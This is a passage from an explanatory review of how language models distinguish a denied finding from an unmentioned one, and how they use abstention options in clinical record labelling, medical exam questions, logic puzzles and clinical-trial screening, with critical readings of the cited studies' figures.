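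Later users of the data have not always kept the labels separate. *A Lightweight API-Based Approach for Building Flexible Clinical NLP Systems* counted "undecided/unknown" as "not being in the document". That is reasonable for testing whether software can find the diseases a document mentions, but it would be a mistake to reuse those labels as a list of diseases the patients did not have.

### How consistently models separate "no" from silence

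Even with a clear policy, a model has to recognise which kind of record it is reading. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) describes two difficult cases. In the first, the question was whether the patient had visual symptoms before admission, but the note described only a current neurological examination and not the earlier symptoms. JEV, the system under test, left the answer uncertain, while a Qwen language model answered "no". In the second, chest pain appeared in a list several lines long, with a denial at the start or end that covered every item, so "chest pain" could easily be mistaken for a positive finding. The examples were hand-picked, so they do not show how common such errors are.

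Murin measured the problem on a much larger scale, using discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a research database of US hospital records. Each of the 17 fields, which included kidney injury, living alone and home nursing after discharge, could be labelled "yes", "no" or "not_documented". Murin wrote three prompts: a prose explanation of the task, an instruction to find the evidence before choosing a label, and a questionnaire. All three stated that a field the summary doesn't mention should be labelled "not_documented", not "no".

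Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, labelled the same 1,500 summaries with each prompt. Murin turned off random variation in the output, then calculated kappa for each field and each pair of prompts. The table gives the medians, and its last row compares the two models' labels under the same prompt.

| Comparison | Three labels | "No" and "not_documented" merged |
|---|---|---|
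| Between prompts, GPT-5.4 nano | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Between prompts, GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Between models, same prompt | 0.32 to 0.43 | 0.68 to 0.70 |

With all three labels, switching models changed the output more than rewording the prompt did. In both cases, most disagreements involved "not_documented". In a larger set of 6,500 summaries, Murin counted 24,523 disagreements between the smaller model's labels under different prompts. Of these, 68.6% were between "no" (the finding is denied) and "not_documented" (it is not mentioned), 29.4% were between "yes" and "not_documented", and 1.9% were between "yes" and "no".

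Merging two labels removes the disagreements between them, so some improvement in raw agreement was inevitable. Kappa can still fall, because merging also increases the agreement expected by chance, and it did fall for a few fields, including whether the patient had a do-not-resuscitate order.

None of these figures measures accuracy. All three prompts could produce the same wrong label, and Murin had no human annotations to compare the labels with. Murin also merged the labels afterwards instead of running a two-label prompt. The summaries came from one hospital, and both models belong to the same family.

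The larger model was not more consistent on every field. For kidney injury, its kappa between prompts was 0.40 lower than the smaller model's with three labels, but 0.06 higher after merging "no" and "not_documented". Palliative care consultations and referrals to cardiac rehabilitation followed the same pattern. On these fields, the larger model was mainly the one that switched between "no" and "not_documented", since merging them raised its kappa more than the smaller model's. Murin instead attributes the pattern to the smaller model, claiming that it confused the two labels while the larger model rarely did.

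The prompts may be partly responsible. They share a general rule about silence, but their instructions for individual fields differ. One field records whether the patient has long-term cognitive impairment, such as dementia. If a patient had delirium, a sudden state of confusion, and the summary does not describe the patient's earlier mental state, the model should answer "no" under the prose prompt and may answer either "no" or "not_documented" under the evidence-first prompt. In the questionnaire, one sentence calls for "no" and another calls for "not_documented".

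The field for palliative care has a similar gap. If a summary mentions a "palliative approach" but no consultation, the evidence-first prompt calls for "no". The other two prompts specify only that such a mention doesn't count, so the model has to choose between "no" and "not_documented". The answers of a model that follows instructions more closely could vary more between prompts like these, although Murin did not test this explanation.

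A prompt's wording can affect whether a model answers "no" or "not_documented". During development, the questionnaire prompt often produced different labels from the other two prompts, such as "no" for cognitive impairment where they produced "not_documented". Murin had the larger model rewrite the prompt, and the targeted disagreements fell from 547 to 75. The final version warns against answering "no" just because the hospital stay looks uncomplicated or the patient is clear-headed at discharge. The rewrite made the questionnaire more consistent with the other prompts, but not necessarily more accurate.

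### Writing a rule for each field

A general instruction that silence is not "no" leaves too many cases undecided, so each field needs its own rule. The table gives a weak set of definitions and a better one for the question "Does the patient currently smoke tobacco?"

| Label | Weak definition | Better definition |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Smoker | The note states that the patient smokes now, for example "20 a day". |
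| No | Not a smoker | The note states that the patient does not smoke now, for example "never smoked", "quit in 2009" or "denies tobacco, alcohol and drugs". |
| Not documented | Unclear or unsure | The note does not state whether the patient smokes now. Do not infer an answer from age, diagnosis or a normal chest examination. |

The weak definitions do not specify how to label an ex-smoker. "Not a smoker" could also describe a patient whose note never mentions smoking, so it permits the closed reading, in which silence counts as absence, without stating it. Because the last label is defined as "Unsure", the model may choose it when it has trouble reading the note, even if the note contains the answer.

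Errors by TrialGPT show why such details matter. Its labels included both "not enough information" and "not applicable". Jin and colleagues examined 26 wrong labels from the GPT-4 version and attributed 26.9% to unclear or overlapping definitions. In another 30.7%, the model answered "not enough information" although a reader could have inferred the answer from the note. A definition should therefore specify how much inference to allow, as i2b2 did by separating textual from intuitive judgments. The smoking definitions above allow very little, but a study meant to identify every patient with diabetes might reasonably accept an insulin prescription as evidence.

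For some fields, it is safe to use a closed reading, which treats anything the record doesn't mention as absent. A rule for kidney transplants might read, "If a full discharge summary does not mention a transplant, count the patient as not having had one." The rule should name the type of document, because a one-line triage note could easily omit a transplant that a discharge summary would include.

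Whether to merge "no" and "not documented" depends on what information would be lost. In the invented nausea data, none of the 350 patients with a documented denial had nausea, compared with 22% of the 450 patients with silent notes. Merging them creates a group of 800 in which 12.5% had nausea, and a researcher can no longer identify the patients who definitely did not have it. Coding the whole group as "no" would also make nausea look less common than it was. Merging loses almost nothing for transplants, so higher agreement between prompts is a good reason to merge the categories there, but it is a weak reason for nausea.

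Researchers can usually postpone this decision by having the model record all three labels. They can merge two of them later, which is how Murin obtained the higher kappas, but they would have to return to the notes to split a merged label. Vera Zúñiga also recommends keeping "unknown" separate from "absent" throughout the process.

Separate labels can still be unreliable. Murin suggests comparing kappa before and after merging the labels for each field, and treating a large rise as a warning that the model may be making a distinction the text doesn't support. If researchers need the distinction in such a field, Murin proposes asking about it in a separate question. Someone should also check a sample of the notes labelled "no" to confirm that each contains a denial.

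## How models respond when an uncertainty option is added

Adding "not documented" to a list of labels lets a model correctly label a record that lacks the relevant information, but the model may choose that label too rarely or too often. In some experiments with exam questions or logic puzzles, models rarely chose an option such as "I don't know", even when all the other options were wrong. In others, they chose "Unknown" for about a third of the questions, although every question had an answer.

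### Medical questions with the right answer removed

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when the right answer is missing from the listed options. They used two sets of medical exam questions, MedMCQA and MedQA, and the Clinical Challenges from the medical journal JAMA, which describe difficult real cases and ask what the doctor should do next. They replaced the right answer to each question with "None of the above". For example, if a question listed a skin biopsy, the best next step, with three worse steps, "None of the above" would replace the biopsy, and a model could be right only by rejecting the other three.

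The table shows results on the JAMA cases for four of the 17 models and the average for all 17. The last column is the *humility deficit*, the difference between how often a model picks the right answer when the list contains it and how often it abstains when the list doesn't.

| Model | Picked the right answer when listed | Picked "None of the above" when it was missing | Humility deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
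| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 50.7% | 27.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 29.8% | 39.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.7% | 19.5% | 39.2 points |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.5% | 7.3% | 23.2 points |
| Average of 17 models | 52.5% | 26.0% | 26.5 points |

Picking at random would give 25% in both columns of rates, so the average model was barely better than chance at rejecting a list of wrong answers. Longer lists made this harder. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" for 83.8% of cases when the list had one wrong answer, but only 50.7% when it had three.

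Guo and colleagues conclude that the deficit worsens as models get larger. It did in the Gemma family, but the smallest Gemma model's deficit is small only because it seldom found the right answer either. The largest Gemma model chose "None of the above" more often. Guo and colleagues also describe GPT-5.2 as having the lowest abstention rate of all the models, but in their results it chose "None of the above" most often on the JAMA cases.

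The wording of the option made a large difference. When Guo and colleagues instead replaced the right answer with "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose it in 25% of the JAMA cases. When they used "I need assistance", the model chose it in 20%. The researchers suspect that models avoid options that give them less authority, and that training on human feedback causes this, but they did not test either explanation.

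Guo and colleagues treat the three options as equivalent because each one avoids a wrong answer, but the options have different meanings. If a patient needs a biopsy and the list doesn't include it, a model that identifies biopsy as the next step can truthfully choose "None of the above" but not "I don't know". Some of the drop from 50% to 25% may therefore come from interpreting the options correctly. The model's wrong choices are still wrong, but some may be defensible, since the second-best step may be reasonable when the best one is missing. Guo and colleagues did not examine how close the wrong answers were to the right one.

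In a separate test, the options were "I don't know", "None of the above" and three wrong answers. The models were told to choose "None of the above" if they could confidently rule out every answer, and "I don't know" if they were too uncertain to decide. On the JAMA cases, the models chose "I don't know" 5% of the time on average and a wrong answer 71% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases in all three sets.

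Only four of the 17 models responded to the new option as expected, by moving some of their other answers to "I don't know". The others hardly used it, but its presence still changed how often they chose "None of the above" or a wrong answer. GPT-5.2's rate of wrong answers rose 3 percentage points on the JAMA cases and fell 2 points on MedQA. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rate instead fell 6 points on JAMA and rose 7 on MedQA. GPT-5.2 answered only 400 questions per set, so 3 points is 12 questions, and the study's settings left some randomness in the output. Guo and colleagues state in their summary that merely including "I don't know" increases wrong answers, but their results support this only for some combinations of model, question set and prompt.

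*Second Guess* (2026) uses such instability by asking a model each question twice, adding "I don't know" as an option the second time, and treating any change of answer as an abstention.

### Logic puzzles with an "Unknown" option

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, added an uncertainty option to two sets of logic puzzles in which it was never correct. Each puzzle gives some facts and a conclusion that is either true or false. For example, given that all nurses wear badges and Ana is a nurse, the conclusion that Ana wears a badge is true. Most of the actual puzzles are harder, and those in one set take up to 20 steps.

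Three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, attempted the puzzles with and without "Unknown" as a third option. Ling and colleagues used copies hosted for a partner company and warn that these performed very differently from the public versions. Adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the puzzles. Ling and colleagues call this *abstention inflation*. The table gives rounded averages per 1,000 puzzles.

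| Answer | "True" or "False" only | "Unknown" added |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 794 | 595 |
| Wrong | 206 | 60 |
| "Unknown" | – | 345 |

With the option, the models gave about 199 fewer right answers and about 146 fewer wrong ones. Accuracy on answered puzzles rose from 79% to 91%. If the models didn't change their answers to the puzzles they still answered, they had been right on only about 58% of the puzzles they now labelled "Unknown". Adding the option would raise the score if the penalty for each wrong answer were more than about 1.4 points.

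Ling and colleagues then returned to the puzzles labelled "Unknown" and told the models to choose "True" or "False". The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing, which suggests that they could solve some of the puzzles. If they knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, they knew about 32% of them (0.32 + 0.68 ÷ 2 = 0.66). In the new prompt, the researchers also told the models that the puzzle could be solved and that they should pay more attention, which may have helped.

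When the models were forced to answer, their accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83.4%, depending on the model and puzzle set. GPT-5.4-nano had the lowest accuracy, on the set with the longest puzzles, where it had previously answered "Unknown" 69.4% of the time. Ling and colleagues present this as their clearest case against genuine uncertainty, but the model's forced answers were barely more accurate than coin flips, so "Unknown" was a reasonable response.

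"Unknown" was still the wrong label for these puzzles, because it wrongly implies that the facts are insufficient. When Ling and colleagues had the models choose between two explanations for their abstentions, the models selected "unanswerable" rather than "too difficult for them" in at least 94.6% of cases. A model's statement that information is missing is therefore weak evidence that the information is actually missing.

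When Ling and colleagues asked three more times about each puzzle labelled "Unknown", the models gave the same answer all three times for 66.1% of the puzzles. Moving "Unknown" to a different position in the list of options changed how often the models chose it by at most 4.1 percentage points.

### What the random word and the probes show

To test whether the word "Unknown" caused the abstention, Ling and colleagues replaced it with "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose these words almost as often as "Unknown", differing by at most 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that adding an extra option causes the abstention, whatever the option means.

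However, the instruction still asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", and the options were "True", "False" and "Triangular". A sensible reader would match the odd word to "undetermined", and one model explained that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The test shows that a meaningless label can work if the instruction supplies its meaning, but not that models would choose such a label without that hint.

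Ling and colleagues also argue that models reach the right answer and then replace it with "Unknown". To test this, they used a separate program to classify which answer the models' written reasoning supported. Adding "Unknown" raised the program's error rate only from 34.4% to 37.0%, far less than the fall in the models' accuracy. But for the puzzles where the models abstained, the reasoning supported the right answer 40.6% of the time and the opposite answer 37.4%. That difference could easily be due to chance, as Ling and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix.

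One example suggests that the reasoning itself changed. Without the "Unknown" option, GPT-5.4-nano combined five facts to prove a conclusion. With the option, it flagged that one step was not stated directly, did not try to derive it, and answered "Unknown".

In another example, the facts imply that Jack is human and state that he is either a human or a phone. The question is whether he is an iPhone. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that nothing in the facts makes him one and answered "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues count this reasoning as having reached the right answer, "False". But the model showed only that the facts don't establish that Jack is an iPhone, and missed the step that rules it out. Treating a claim that isn't established as one that is ruled out is like assuming that a patient record rules out a condition because it doesn't mention it.

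Ling and colleagues also examined Olmo-3-7B, a smaller model whose internals are open to researchers. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and they used the *logit lens* to estimate what the model would output if it stopped at a given layer. When the prompt offered "Unknown", the probability of that word rose sharply in the last 8 of 33 layers. The rise was largest in the version trained to follow instructions and smallest in a version trained only with reinforcement learning after pretraining, which suggests that instruction training contributes to abstention inflation. They tracked only the probability of "Unknown", not of "True" or "False", so the result does not show that the earlier layers contained the right answer.

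### How both findings can be true

Abstaining was always correct on the questions that Guo and colleagues altered, but never on the main puzzles of Ling and colleagues. A model that abstained on 30% of questions, regardless of their content, would therefore appear to abstain too little in the first study and too much in the second.

The same model can make both errors. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports on models that answer questions about images. When the experimenters added "None of the above" to questions about bird photographs, the accuracy of InternVL 2.5-8B fell from 61.4% to 55.7%. When they removed the right answer, the model chose "None of the above" only 17.7% of the time.

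A fair test therefore needs both questions that the given facts can settle and questions that they can't. Ling and colleagues included 600 puzzles of the second kind, and the models answered "Unknown" for 85.1% of them. The models overused the option, choosing it for 34.5% of the solvable puzzles, but they chose it much more often when it was correct.

Nobody seems to have rerun either experiment on models released since mid-2026, but Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on some of them in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*. They wrote two versions of 194 questions about Arctic research, one with the right answer among the options and one without it. Both versions included the option "I abstain from answering". When the right answer was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained 36.1% to 48.5% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63.0% of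 the time. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two of the eight models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each.

The choice of model affected abstention much more than whether the options included a right answer. But the models had to answer without the research papers. A model that hasn't learned a finding can't detect that it is missing from the list, so for many of these questions it may have been reasonable to abstain both with and without the right answer listed.

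Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, asked models questions about long passages and gave them the text they needed, which is closer to reading a patient record. For two in every five questions, the right answer was not among the options. When the options included "none of these", Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong option on 10.3% of the questions with no right option and declined to answer 18.0% of those with one. For Qwen3-32B, an older open model, the figures were 52.2% and 10.9%.

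Eltahir and colleagues also had the models match five questions to one shared list of about 20 answers. The instructions permitted "none", but the list did not include it. Qwen3-32B chose an answer for 99.3% of the questions that had no right answer. The longer list and the harder task may explain part of this, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of listing the option. The result still suggests that mentioning an uncertainty option in the instructions may not be enough.

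The effect of question format is unclear. Ling and colleagues found that adding "Unknown" to four-option questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. On MedQA, their models chose it at most 2.5% of the time. Using the letters A, B and C for the puzzle answers made little difference, so the letters do not explain why results differed between the puzzles and the four-option questions. But the puzzle instructions mentioned that a conclusion might be undetermined, while the instructions for the four-option questions only had an extra option added at the end of the list. Most of the four-option questions also tested knowledge, while the puzzles asked what follows from a given text. Either difference could have contributed.

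Some models overuse the option on four-option questions. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) describes adding "Cannot be determined" to ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. One version of SmolLM2, a small open model, chose the new option for 7.1% of the questions. Another version, trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, chose it for 86.5%, and its accuracy fell by 49 points. By comparison, Ling and colleagues' models chose "Unknown" at most 1% of the time on ARC-Challenge.

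Earlier messages in a conversation can also change how often a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested models on claims that the evidence provided did not settle. When the claim appeared as the model's own confident earlier statement, Gemma's abstention rate fell by 31.9 points. When a user insisted on the claim, gpt-oss's rate rose by 41.3 points, although this may be because the user asked the model to confirm something it couldn't confirm. Asking a model to check an earlier label could therefore produce a different rate of "not documented" than asking it for a new label.

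### Confidence as a cause of abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests whether abstention depends on a model's confidence or on superficial features of the question, using 1,000 four-option factual questions. The experimenters measured each model's confidence without an abstention option, then asked the same questions with one. In GPT-4o, confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or topic. GPT-4o abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77%, a cautious threshold.

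To test whether confidence affects how often a model abstains, the experimenters changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B while it was answering. They first measured how its activity differed between questions where it strongly preferred answering to abstaining and questions where that preference was weak. They then added or subtracted this difference, a technique called *activation steering*. Steering towards low confidence produced an abstention rate of 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence reduced it to 7.0%.

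This is good evidence that the internal state controls the choice, but it is less clear that the state is purely confidence. The experimenters defined it partly by how much the model favoured abstaining, so we would expect it to have some effect on abstention. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) partly addresses this problem with Gemma 4. The researchers isolated activity linked to the confidence that the model states in words, then removed the part that overlapped with confidence computed from token probabilities. Steering the remaining activity towards low confidence still increased abstention.

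Even if low confidence causes models to abstain, they may not abstain on the questions they would otherwise get wrong. Without the option to abstain, GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the factual questions correctly. With it, the model abstained on 56.6%, and its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. The confidence that models stated in words also helped predict their abstentions, although it distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did.

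The experimenters also told the models that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had a correct answer. Given that instruction, the four models they analysed abstained between 27% and 82% of the time. They left out a fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time.

Low confidence is also a poor signal that a record lacks a fact. A model can confidently answer "no" when a note doesn't mention chest pain, and have low confidence when a note gives the answer in an abbreviation. If it abstained based on confidence alone, it would wrongly label the first note "no" and the second "not evaluable."

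### Physicians and models using the same label

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, compared how physicians and models use an abstention label. Ten physicians and nine models graded short answers to German medical exam questions as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.68% for the easiest group of questions to 13.74% for the hardest.

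Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers overall, and most showed little or no increase with difficulty. Gemini 3 Flash never abstained, yet it agreed with the physicians' majority view almost as well as an individual physician did (kappa 0.69 versus 0.71). The two models that abstained most, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, agreed with the physicians least, so frequent abstention was not a sign of good judgment.

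The comparison does not show that the models were overconfident. Most of the physicians worked in neurology, so they had good reason to abstain on questions from other specialties, and all the graders could see a reference answer. Philipp and colleagues also caution that they compared the median of the physicians' individual rates with a single overall rate for each model, so the comparison isn't matched. The label concerned the grader's expertise, and the task involved no patient records.

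### What carries over to patient records

Guo and colleagues removed the right option from a list, and Ling and colleagues added an option that was not needed, whereas Watanabe and colleagues removed a fact from a patient's record for ClinDet-Bench. A model that fails to detect that an exam question lacks its right answer may still detect that a note does not mention smoking, because it can check the note.

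Labelling a record "yes", "no" or "not documented" has more in common with the logic puzzles. In both tasks, the model must decide whether a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Models may therefore overuse "not documented" when the answer takes several steps to work out, for example when it requires adding up drug doses from different parts of a record. This is an inference from the similarity of the tasks, not a measured result. Finding the words "never smoked" is much easier than solving a 20-step puzzle, although the models also answered "Unknown" to more than 20% of some groups of puzzles with only one to three steps. TrialGPT made a related error on patient notes, answering "not enough information" when a reader could have inferred the answer.

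How much each kind of error matters depends on how many records lack the fact. Suppose a model chooses "not documented" for 85.1% of the records that lack the fact and 34.5% of those that contain it, matching the rates for Ling and colleagues' models on puzzles.

| Records that lack the answer | "Not documented" labels that are correct | "Yes" and "no" labels that are premature judgments |
|---|---|---|
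| 10% | 22% | 2% |
| 50% | 71% | 19% |
| 85% | 93% | 56% |

If few records lack the answer, most of the "not documented" labels are unnecessary abstentions. If 85% lack it, nearly all of those labels are right, but more than half of the "yes" and "no" labels have no basis in the record. About 85% of Spiero and colleagues' GP notes did not mention chest pain. An instruction that makes the model more willing to abstain would help in the last row but do harm in the first.

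The instruction should also specify the reason for abstaining. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) distinguishes between telling a model to abstain if it is unsure and if none of the choices is correct. Neither instruction fits a record that lacks the needed information, because the model may be sure of its guess, and "no" may be true of the patient even if it isn't written in the note. An instruction based on what is written in the note, like the earlier definition of "not documented" for smoking, avoids both problems.

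A research team can check for both errors with pairs of records, as Wilcox and colleagues did with exam questions. The team would take notes that state whether the patient smokes, delete every such statement from a copy of each note, and have the model label both versions. A model that reads the notes properly should label the original "yes" or "no" and the copy "not documented". If it labels both versions "no" or both "not documented", its label did not depend on the deleted statements.

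## Recognising insufficient evidence in real clinical tasks

A clinical trial has inclusion criteria, which a patient must meet to join, and exclusion criteria, which rule a patient out. A screener checks each criterion against the patient's record, but the record often doesn't show whether the patient meets it. If a trial excludes people who took steroids in the past month and the notes contain no list of medicines, the screener has to ask the patient. A model that screens patients will therefore often need to label a criterion as not evaluable.

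### Trial screening

TrialGPT (2023) labelled each inclusion criterion "included", "not included", "not enough information" or "not applicable". For exclusion criteria, "excluded" and "not excluded" replaced the first two labels. Jin and colleagues had three physicians label 1,015 patient-criterion pairs, then agree on a final label for each. GPT-4 matched the agreed label for 87.3% of pairs, and the individual physicians matched it for 88.7% to 90.0%. On exclusion criteria, GPT-4 tended to confuse "not excluded", "not enough information" and "not applicable". Later systems kept similar lists. *TrialMatchAI* (2025), for example, uses "Unclear" and "Irrelevant" alongside two labels for definite answers.

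Overall accuracy does not show how often a model recognises that information is missing. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?*, by He, Gao and colleagues, gives separate results for the label "insufficient", which means that information is missing or unresolved. The study compared two models on 2,048 pairs of a patient and a condition. JEV, a decision model from TypeSafe, returns one label and a probability for each permitted label, but no explanation. Qwen Flash is a fast, general-purpose language model, and a schema limited it to the same labels. Both models received the same label definitions.

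The pairs came from three sources:

- **TrialGPT:** 774 of the pairs that the physicians had labelled, based mostly on short synthetic patient summaries.
- **MIMIC-III:** 322 yes-or-no questions about real hospital notes. A language model wrote the questions and people reviewed them.
- **MIMIC-IV:** 952 questions about real hospital records, based on the criteria for a trial of the blood thinner apixaban.

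The table shows the results when each request contained all the questions about one record. "Found" means that the model answered "insufficient" and the reference label was also "insufficient". "Unneeded" means that the model answered "insufficient" but the reference label was "met" or "not met".

| Source | JEV: found | JEV: unneeded | Qwen: found | Qwen: unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrialGPT | 164 of 243 | 80 of 495 | 119 of 243 | 25 of 495 |
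| MIMIC-III | 80 of 142 | 10 of 180 | 14 of 142 | 2 of 180 |
| MIMIC-IV | 29 of 30 | 34 of 922 | 25 of 30 | 24 of 922 |

The largest difference was on MIMIC-III, where recall for "insufficient" was 56.3% for JEV and 9.9% for Qwen. JEV also had a higher macro-F1, 0.768 against 0.534, but this advantage came entirely from the "insufficient" label. Of the 180 questions that could be answered from the notes, Qwen got 167 right and JEV got 163.

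For the 142 questions without an answer, Qwen chose "not met" about 107 times and "met" about 21 times. Most of its errors therefore followed the closed reading, which treats anything the record doesn't mention as absent, even though Qwen's instructions defined a label for missing information. JEV made the same mistake just over 50 times.

The two models had nearly equal macro-F1 scores on the TrialGPT pairs, but JEV found 45 more of the insufficient cases and abstained unnecessarily 55 more times. The better choice depends on whether overlooking missing information is worse than checking a record unnecessarily.

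The results look best on MIMIC-IV, where all 30 insufficient cases came from a single question, which asked whether the patient's lowest recorded ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat) was 40% or less. The answer depends on whether the record contains one measurement, so a high score does not show that a model would also notice a missing symptom history. JEV wrongly labelled fewer than 4% of the answerable MIMIC-IV questions "insufficient", but because only 3% of all the questions lacked an answer, these errors made up more than half of its 63 "insufficient" labels.

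Two of the published examples illustrate the opposite errors. In one, a criterion required symptoms of a certain duration, but the summary listed symptoms without their duration. Qwen answered "met", while JEV correctly answered "insufficient". In the other, the question was whether symptoms of pancreatitis had begun shortly before admission. The order of events in the note was enough to work out the answer. Qwen answered correctly, but JEV answered "insufficient". The language models in Ling and colleagues' puzzle experiments made a similar error when they labelled solvable problems "Unknown".

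### Batching, thinking and probabilities

He, Gao and colleagues also sent the models each question in a separate request. JEV's results hardly changed, but on MIMIC-IV Qwen found only 12 of the 30 cases with insufficient evidence, compared with 25 when it received the questions together.

Each set-up ran only once, so some of this difference could be chance. MIMIC-III provides a rough check, because almost every record there had just one question, which made the two set-ups nearly identical. Qwen still changed 28 of its 322 labels (9%), so its output varies from run to run. It changed a similar share on MIMIC-IV, 77 of 952 (8%). But when the questions were combined, Qwen corrected 13 of the 30 insufficient cases and made no new errors among them, and random variation would rarely be so one-sided. Combining the questions probably helped Qwen with this particular question. A missing measurement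 may be easier to notice beside questions that the record does answer, but nobody has tested that.

In another experiment, Qwen generated reasoning before giving its final labels. This produced 19 more correct labels overall on the TrialGPT pairs but 6 fewer correct "insufficient" labels. On MIMIC-IV, it produced one more correct label overall and 5 fewer correct "insufficient" labels. Longer reasoning may give a model more opportunities to infer an answer, which improves accuracy when the record contains one but causes errors when it doesn't.

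With thinking, macro-F1 rose by 2.4 points on TrialGPT and 3.0 on MIMIC-III, and fell by 2.9 on MIMIC-IV. These changes are small and could all be due to chance. Two runs of Qwen without thinking that differed only in maximum output length were 1.7 points apart on the TrialGPT pairs. Thinking had a clearer effect on speed, as the median time per record was 2.3 to 4.3 times as long.

JEV's probabilities allow a check that the study could not make for Qwen. He, Gao and colleagues sorted JEV's labels into ten groups by probability and compared each group's average probability with its accuracy. The average gap was about 3 percentage points on TrialGPT and MIMIC-IV but about 10 on MIMIC-III, the set on which JEV missed the largest share of insufficient cases. They also counted the errors among labels with a probability of at least 0.9, of which fewer than 10% should be wrong:

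| Source | Labels with probability of at least 0.9 | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TrialGPT | 196 | 20 (10%) |
| MIMIC-III | 172 | 20 (12%) |
| MIMIC-IV | 560 | 19 (3%) |

The counts combine all the labels, so they do not show how many of these confident errors were premature judgments. That number matters most to a team deciding which labels to check by hand.

JEV also returns a "confidence" score, which is easy to misread. With K permitted labels, the score is

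(highest probability − 1/K) ÷ (1 − 1/K)

If the highest probability is 0.60, the score is 0.40 with three labels and 0.47 with four. The model's estimated chance of being right is 0.60 in both cases.

### Deleting the facts that a trial depends on

*Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes TrialGPT 2.0, which assesses a whole trial at once instead of labelling each criterion as TrialGPT did. It lists the missing information, scores the patient's fit for the trial from 0 to 100, and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1.

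The test of the confidence score used 100 pairs of a patient and a trial. For each pair, GPT-5.4 made two edited copies of the patient profile, one missing a detail irrelevant to the trial, such as an unrelated past illness, and one missing a critical detail, such as the stage of the cancer or the result of a required biomarker test. The edits deleted information without replacing it with a conflicting value. Removing irrelevant details changed the confidence only slightly, while removing critical details lowered it more.

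This is encouraging, because a system that reacted only to shorter profiles would have lowered its confidence in both cases. But the developers designed the system to lower its confidence when information is missing, so the test confirms that the score works as intended. It does not show that the system lists the deleted fact as missing, or that the drop in confidence is large enough for a clinician to notice.

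A drop in confidence also has little effect on what the clinician sees first. TrialGPT 2.0 ranks trials by fit and uses confidence only to break ties. It labels any trial with a fit score above 90 "Highly Recommended". A trial can therefore top the list even when a critical fact is missing. That may suit a search tool, since a clinician can order the missing test, but it would be a bad way to fill in a research table.

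Fang and colleagues also compared TrialGPT 2.0 with clinicians on 900 pairs from the US National Cancer Institute. The clinicians placed 59 pairs in a middle category for patients who were currently ineligible but whose eligibility could change with more information or a change in some clinical factor. TrialGPT 2.0 put only 27 of these 59 pairs (46%) in its own middle category, while agreement was 87% on eligible pairs and 93% on definitely ineligible ones. Because the category combines missing information with known facts that may change, the 46% does not show how well the system recognises either one separately.

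### "Unmet" or "unknown" in everyday use

Callies, Bodinier and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline*, describe a screening tool that the company Inato tested at 30 US research sites. OpenAI's o1 model read images of the record pages and labelled each criterion "met", "unmet" or "unknown". Staff could then confirm or correct the labels. The data covered 485 patients and 7,021 labels, 87% of which were correct.

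For "unknown", precision was 97% and recall 99%, far better than anything in the JEV study. But the staff saw the model's label before giving their own. Records averaged 28 pages, and if a busy coordinator accepted "unknown" without searching the record, the label counted as correct. The 99% recall may therefore partly measure how readily staff accepted the model's label.

The staff mostly objected to labels that would have kept a patient out of a trial, and these labels made up more than 80% of the errors. When the model labelled an exclusion criterion "met", that matched the reference label only 59% of the time. Callies and colleagues suggest that coordinators hesitate to rule out a patient without investigating further. They conclude that nobody has found a single threshold for calling a criterion "unmet" instead of "unknown", particularly when the record is incomplete.

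Their figures imply that nearly all the corrections to these exclusion labels went from "met" to "unmet", with very few going to "unknown". More would be expected to go to "unknown" if the coordinators only wanted to keep looking. The reason may be that when staff judged only the patient as a whole, the team used a decision tree to infer the reference labels for individual criteria. Some "unmet" labels may therefore reflect a decision to keep the patient under consideration rather than evidence that the patient lacked the condition.

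The tool's instructions are also unclear about what counts as insufficient information. The prompt that Callies and colleagues published does not define the term. It asks the model to give a reason and to answer true or false on whether the patient meets the criterion.

### Filling in a disease registry

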